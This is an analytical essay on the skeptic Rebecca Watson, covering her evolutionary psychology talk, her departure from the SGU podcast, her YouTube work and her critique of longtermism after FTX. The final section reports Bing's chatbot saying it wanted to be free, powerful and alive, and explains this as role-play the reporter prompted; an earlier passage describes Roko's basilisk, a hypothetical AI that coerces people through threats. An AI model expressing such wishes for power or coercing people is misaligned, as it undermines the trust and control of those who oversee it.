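Watson was weakest when she criticized the researchers rather than their studies. She said that evolutionary psychologists looked for reasons to keep women at home, and that people had used the claim that "men evolved to rape" as an excuse for not trying to stop rape. She named no researcher who had argued this. Clint pointed out that Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer, in their well-known book on rape and evolution, rejected the inference from "natural" to "good" nine times. David Buss and David Schmitt, two prominent evolutionary psychologists, thought the evidence fell far short of showing that rape was an adaptation.

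She could have defended a weaker charge that didn't accuse anyone of bad intentions. In a *Scientific American* article that the biologist Jeremy Yoder quoted in his blog post *Evolutionary psychology*, the anthropologist Kate Clancy complained that the conclusions of bad research in the field so often match what people already believe, for instance that men care about looks and women about money. That is a reason to check such results more carefully.

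### The whole field, or only the headlines?

Watson's defenders said she had been attacking popular distortions of evolutionary psychology. The 2012 blog post *Debunking evolutionary psychology* called Clint's reading unfair for that reason. *How Girls Evolved to Shop*, NZ Skeptics' advance notice for her New Zealand tour, supports them, since it asked how many "pop-sci headlines" people could believe. The historian Richard Carrier later credited her with showing how much of what people find stupid about the field comes from the media.

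Her own words count against them, and Clint was right that she had condemned a field she knew mostly from newspapers. After giving the talk in Berlin, she told an interviewer that she had used it to "slam evolutionary psychology for half an hour", and that anyone who looked past the headlines to the studies would find pseudoscience. When someone at Skepticon asked whether there was any good evolutionary psychology, she shrugged and said there probably was, but that it was boring and did not get into the media.

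James Croft, a humanist writer, defended her on different grounds: he thought it reasonable to expect some exaggeration in a funny talk for a lay audience. The philosopher John Wilkins rejected this defense in *Eww, I stepped in some evolutionary psychology and other crap* (2012), because skeptics do not excuse homeopaths or opponents of vaccination for being popular. He also rebuked those of Watson's supporters who dismissed Clint as a men's rights activist instead of answering him. Croft has a point about tone, but the facts in a joke still need to be right if the audience is supposed to learn from it.

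However, Watson's talk was not "science denialism" by the definition Clint used. A denialist rejects a scientific consensus, and there was none for her to reject. In 2011 the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne had himself written that no hypothesis in evolutionary psychology could be disproved by data, which is close to what Watson said at Skepticon. Mark Hoofnagle, who drew up the list of denialist tactics that Clint applied to her, thought she was somewhat unfair to the field but did not consider the talk denialism.

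Coyne soon took a more favourable view of evolutionary psychology. In *Is evolutionary psychology worthless?* (2012), he answered "Certainly not!" Kurzban, an evolutionary psychologist, gave Clint some of the credit in *Coyne Flips and Groundhog Days* (2012). He speculated that Clint had made it embarrassing for skeptics to attack the field without reading its research. But the following July, at a panel that Skepchick (2013) put on at a convention, Myers said of evolutionary psychology, "I despise it." None of the three panellists worked in the field. In *A defense of evolutionary psychology (mostly by Steve Pinker)* (2013), Coyne wrote that it pained him to see skeptics being so dogmatic.

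### Leaving the podcast

None of this obviously harmed Watson's career. Skepticon booked her again, and *Popular Science* gave her a blog. Skepchick won the 2012 Ockham Award for best skeptic blog from the British magazine *The Skeptic*. The network still had more than 20 bloggers around the world in 2017.

By then she had left the SGU. She announced her departure on 27 December 2014, the day her last episode came out. In *Why I’ve Left SGU*, published on Skepchick, she wrote that the audience had grown from a few hundred listeners to more than 150,000 a week during her nine years there. People she described as mostly "male supremacists" had spent the last three years demanding that the show fire her, and she said they were the main reason she had stayed so long. She wrote that the decision was entirely her own and that her reasons would probably disappoint anyone hoping for drama. She said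 that doing the same job every week had worn her down, that it paid "peanuts", and that she had no control over anything at the company.

A wiki biography of Watson attributes her departure to burnout and a wish to concentrate on her own projects. That fits her statement but omits her mention of money and her rent. She showed no ill will towards her co-hosts, told readers to keep listening and said she might return as a guest.

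One of the projects was Quiz-o-Tron 9000, a live panel show in which scientists competed against comedians. It drew on her years of playing a science quiz on the SGU almost every week and organising evenings in bars. She planned to take the show to several more cities and start a new podcast.

To pay for all this she turned to Patreon, a website where people make regular payments to writers, video makers and other artists. Watson already had a page there, but admitted that she had not been consistently delivering the rewards it offered supporters. She now called it the best way for people to make sure she kept working. The arrangement dealt with both of her complaints about the podcast, because her income would depend on her own audience and she could decide what to make. It also left her without a larger show to bring in new listeners. Several people commented under her announcement that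 they had started listening to the SGU because of her and might now stop, and one said the news had prompted them to start supporting her on Patreon.

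## The YouTube channel and her criticism of longtermism, 2022–2026

By 2022 Watson worked mainly on YouTube, where she had opened a channel in 2006. She scripts each video and posts the transcript on Skepchick. In autumn 2026 the transcripts took about six to nine minutes to read. She formally closed the Skepchick blog network in 2023, after most of the writers had moved on to other projects, and Skepchick went back to being her own site.

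The channel had 143,000 subscribers in February 2024, 212,000 in May 2025 and 245,000 in February 2026. Later in 2026 it had 263,000 subscribers and 42 million total views. It gained about 4,600 subscribers a month from February 2024 to May 2025 and about 3,700 a month from then to February 2026, so growth slowed a little. Watson has clearly found an audience without the podcast. She now has more subscribers than the SGU had weekly listeners when she left, though some subscribers may never watch her videos.

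Viewers pay for most of Watson's YouTube channel. In *Christian Conman Jim Bakker is Dead* (2026), an unfriendly obituary of the American televangelist, she said that she took no sponsorships and relied "for the most part" on Patreon. She described one advantage of this in *The Monsters Behind “To Catch a Predator”* (2026), about a television show that exposed men looking for sex with minors. YouTube removes advertising from videos on such subjects and, according to Watson, hides them from viewers, so she could not make them without her patrons. But patrons can leave, and they probably already share most of her opinions, so this funding protects her less from pressure by her audience than from pressure by advertisers.

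In *Meet the Fake Redditors Who Make You Hate Women* (2026), Watson accused a public relations firm of stirring up misogyny online for its celebrity clients. She joked that viewers came to her for Hollywood gossip, then said that hers "remains a channel focused on critical thinking". The video was one of at least five she published between 22 and 30 September 2026, and only one of those five examined a scientific study. In *Tim Tebow’s Christian Scam Shouldn’t Shock You* (2026), she discussed a wealth seminar for Christians, which she had hesitated to cover because the sales method was so old. Six weeks later, in *This Shark Diver is Even Worse Than I Thought* (2026), she concluded that no one could go on a shark dive in Oahu with a clean conscience.

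Unlike some of the September videos, *Macklemore Proves Zionists Don’t Care About Antisemitism* (2026) would not have suited a skeptic blog in 2006. It concerns a political remark that the rapper Macklemore made on stage while opening for Ed Sheeran. One quarrel between musicians could not prove the title's claim about a large group of people, and Watson would probably object to a press release that generalised like that.

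### Two claims she checked

The older kind of skepticism is clearest when she examines a popular claim. In *You're Wrong About the History of the Vibrator* (2026), she investigated the story that doctors invented the vibrator to treat "hysteria" in women, not realising that they were bringing their patients to orgasm. She had believed the story herself until she read a discussion on AskHistorians, a Reddit forum, and she spent weeks following it up.

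She traced the story to a single book, *The Technology of Orgasm* (1999) by the historian Rachel Maines. Maines claimed that some Western doctors had massaged female patients to orgasm from the time of Hippocrates until the 1920s, and that the vibrator let them treat more patients in a day. Newspapers praised the book, the American Historical Association gave it a prize, and the story became a play and then a film. Watson thought the story spread so easily because it matched what people already believed about prudish Victorians and ignorant doctors.

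Watson then turned to the historians who had checked Maines's sources. Helen King, a classicist, examined the ancient ones in 2011 and found, among other mistakes, that Maines had credited Plato with words written 500 years after his death. Hallie Lieberman and Eric Schatzberg examined the later ones in 2018. They found no source in the book that openly described a doctor using a vibrator on the clitoris, and none of the English-language sources mentioned anything resembling an orgasm. Watson concluded that Maines had confused clitoral stimulation with pelvic massage, in which doctors usually pressed on the abdomens of both men and women. A Reddit contributor had also found manuals that told doctors how to position themselves so that they could not touch the clitoris.

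Watson concluded that there is "absolutely no evidence" for the story. This goes slightly further than the historians' finding that Maines's own sources do not support her, because somebody could still find a better source. But Maines needed evidence for such a surprising claim, and the manuals suggest that doctors knew what they were avoiding. Watson made clear that others had done the hard work, and she explained it accurately enough for a viewer to check it.

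She was quicker to judge a study of out-of-body experiences. In *UVA “Study” Pretends Out-of-Body Experiences are Real* (2026), she described how researchers recruited 21 people at a Brazilian institute for believers in astral projection. The participants tried to leave their bodies and identify a picture on a laptop in another room. Ten said they had left their bodies and seen it, and three more said they had seen it through a "mental projection". They did no better than chance. The University of Virginia's press office nevertheless highlighted two participants who had described, unprompted, where the researchers were and what they were doing behind closed doors.

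Watson objected that researchers have to decide beforehand what will count as success, because otherwise they can pick out any coincidence afterwards. She added that the researchers had been sitting and taking notes, which is easy to guess. Both points are right, though the press office had already conceded the first by writing that the two descriptions could not count as evidence. The remaining disagreement was over whether the descriptions justified another study.

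She also overstated the result. She said the study "found in favor of the null hypothesis" and added to the evidence that humans have no supernatural powers. Thirteen people's failure to beat chance is good evidence against their claim to have seen the picture, but a test of so few people could easily miss a small effect. The many earlier failures, including those of everyone who tried for Randi's million dollars, are a much better reason for her confidence.

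### From reasonable beliefs to genocide

Watson's criticism of longtermism began in December 2022, when a viewer named Thomas asked her during a monthly livestream what she had believed a year earlier but was no longer sure about. She answered in Skepchick's *How Reasonable Philosophies Led to FTX’s Crypto Scam Collapsing*. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed the month before, and billions of dollars of customers' money was missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

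Watson had found three ideas appealing. The first was effective altruism, and a year earlier she had talked about research suggesting that the best way to help poor people is to give them money. The second was utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. The third was longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Mindscape's *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future* gives a mild definition of longtermism, that people should put "substantial effort" into making the long-term future better. MacAskill, a philosopher, helped to found effective altruism and is the best-known longtermist. Watson's own version was milder still. She hoped that humans would settle other planets, so that one meteor could not kill everybody, and that she might upload her mind to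 a computer and not die.

She argued that the three ideas become dangerous when someone takes all of them very seriously. A committed effective altruist looks for the best cause rather than just a good one, and a utilitarian measures the best cause by total happiness. If the future may contain an enormous number of people, perhaps as uploaded minds that never die, their happiness will exceed anything that people alive today could gain or lose. The best cause is then whatever makes that future more likely, such as space travel or artificial intelligence.

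She argued that by this reasoning, a billionaire trying to reach Mars would matter more than a poor old woman in a Mumbai slum, and Bankman-Fried could excuse taking billions from his customers if the money went towards preventing a pandemic that might end the human race. She also asked what the whole population of Africa was worth against the happiness of 10^45 future "posthumans", and answered that the posthumans "win every time".

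The first conclusion is less shocking than Watson makes it sound. Longtermists can count the billionaire's happiness and the old woman's equally and still want to help him first because of what he might do for others, just as a hospital may vaccinate its nurses first in an epidemic without thinking that nurses' lives are worth more. They can therefore still accept the philosopher Peter Singer's 1971 argument that a stranger ten thousand miles away matters as much as a neighbour's child. Watson quotes that argument and thinks longtermists have to give it up. Her objection is stronger as a complaint about where the money goes. If donors always fund whoever seems most likely to shape the far future, the woman in Mumbai will rarely get any of it.

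### Does the sum work?

The claim about genocide depends on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Africa had about 1.4 billion people in 2022. On a count of lives alone, the expected gain from killing all of them would exceed the loss if it raised the probability of a future with 10^45 people by more than 1.4 × 10^9 divided by 10^45, or 1.4 × 10^−36. Nobody could measure such a small change or rule it out.

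Watson took the figure from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, although it has the wrong number of zeros where it is written out in her transcript. In the paper, 10^45 is the estimate for a Milky Way full of digital minds, the largest of several scenarios. The main calculations use an expected future population of 10^24, and Watson's argument also works with that number. The killing would then have to raise the probability by 1.4 × 10^−15, about one chance in 700 trillion, which is still far too small for anyone to detect.

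She left out whether the killing would make a good future more or less likely. Murdering the people of a continent would more plausibly make it less likely, by starting wars, destroying trust between countries and killing people who might have helped bring it about. The huge number multiplies losses as well as gains, so a longtermist who does the sum honestly has an enormous reason not to commit genocide. Watson could answer that this is the wrong sort of reason, since most people think genocide would be wrong even if it did help, and would not want the question to depend on somebody's guess about a tiny probability.

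Longtermists can accept that answer because they do not have to be utilitarians. They can believe that the far future matters enormously and still hold that some acts are wrong even for its sake. MacAskill had taken this position before Watson's post. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, he publicly condemned any misuse of customers' money and wrote that effective altruists should oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. He noted that he had warned against such reasoning in his book *What We Owe the Future*, published that August. He had also discussed arguments against longtermism at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers organisation he co-founded. Watson called him Bankman-Fried's "mentor" but did not mention his response to the collapse.

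It answers her claim about what longtermists must believe, but it is less reassuring about how they will behave. If a movement tells very rich people that the future of the species may depend on their donations, some of them may decide that the donations matter more than ordinary rules. Watson needed more evidence to show that this happened at FTX. She wrote that Bankman-Fried's beliefs "resulted in" the fraud. Her evidence was that he held the beliefs and committed the fraud, but many financiers with no interest in philosophy have also stolen from their customers.

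Other critics made different arguments at about the same time. *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022) focused on the marketing and public relations behind the movement. A YouTube video by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder was closer to Watson's, and one effective altruist complained in *A critique of longtermism by popular YouTube science channel* that most of it was a "political hit job". The commenter said Hossenfelder had misrepresented longtermists as considering the present generation "expendable" and had dwelt on their connections with billionaires. The complaint about billionaires would apply to Watson too, but the one about misrepresentation applies only in part, because she was mostly describing what the premises could justify and admitted to liking milder versions of all three.

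### The link to eugenics

Watson also asked whether longtermists had "dabbled in eugenics", or tried to improve the human population by controlling who is born, and answered with "a resounding 'yes'". She cited Elon Musk, who had ten children that she knew of and often tweeted about population collapse, and the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who had planned to impregnate 20 women. She also cited two "pronatalists", who campaign for higher birth rates. When a reporter asked them whether choosing embryos for intelligence was eugenics, they joked about putting "hipster eugenicist" on their business cards.

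This was the weakest part of the post. She gave no evidence that Epstein was a longtermist, and wanting many children is not the same as wanting to decide who else may have them. The pronatalists are a better example, since they were selecting embryos for a trait they thought desirable. The campaign group Hope Not Hate has since found connections between the pronatalist movement and the far right, and argues that many pronatalists care more about the supposed quality of babies than their number. It quotes Musk as saying it would probably be bad if "each successive generation of smart people has fewer kids". That supports a link between pronatalism and eugenics. Some people are both pronatalists and longtermists, but other longtermists reject genetic selection as a way of shaping humanity's future, and the case for caring about future people doesn't require it.

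Watson still wanted charities to test whether they were doing any good, and she still hoped that humans would reach the stars. She reconsidered only the third idea, her wish to live forever, because she suspected that the very rich would keep immortality for themselves. She decided to care about people alive now and "the next few generations", and called this "midtermism". She gave no reason to stop there, although a person born in a thousand years can suffer as much as one born in fifty. One sensible reason to concentrate on nearer generations is that people can predict the effects of their actions on their grandchildren far better than on anyone in the distant future.

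Her post does not mention Roko's basilisk, which would have been an easier target. A user called Roko proposed this thought experiment in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, he argued that a powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it and not helped to create it, so merely hearing the argument might put a person at risk. People outside the forum now use it mainly to make fun of LessWrong or technology enthusiasts, according to Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020). It would have been a poor argument against longtermists because most LessWrong users rejected it, some of them because the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat once it existed. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* also points out that almost anyone could post there.

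### Chatbots

Watson worried much less about powerful AI than many longtermists do. In June 2022, a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, a chatbot he worked on, was sentient. In Skepchick's *Is Google’s AI Sentient?*, she said she was not a philosopher or an AI expert, but that the claim raised many red flags. She then reused a script from that January, with a few edits, to argue that "talking isn't communication" because producing words does not show that a speaker means anything by them.

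She returned to the subject in February 2023, after the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose published a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot had said it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. In Skepchick's *What’s ACTUALLY Scary about Bing’s “Artificial Intelligence”* (2023), Watson went through his transcript. When Roose first asked about its "shadow self", the chatbot gave a dull summary of Carl Jung from the web. It gave the alarming answer only after he pressed it to play along. Watson explained that such systems learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, including a lot of science fiction in which machines want their freedom. The chatbot had even mentioned earlier AI systems betraying their creators, which at the time had happened only in fiction.

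This is a good explanation of the conversation, and a better one than a secret wish to be human. But she also said that this kind of AI had "absolutely nothing to do with anything that could be called 'intelligence'", and compared it to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions. That comparison has aged badly, because by late 2026 AI systems built on language models had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which ELIZA's method could never have done. A system that learns by predicting words can acquire abilities far beyond repeating what people tell it. These abilities don't show that such systems are conscious, which was the question about LaMDA.

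Her main fear in 2023 was the more ordinary one that chatbots would mislead people looking for facts. Google had just advertised its chatbot, Bard, with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Watson imagined a ten-year-old asking a search engine about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and getting a conspiracy theory in reply. She borrowed the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's comparison of chatbots to a blurry compressed photograph of the web. She argued that many people already struggled to judge whether a source was trustworthy, and that they would find it harder still if the chatbot did not show them where its answer came from.
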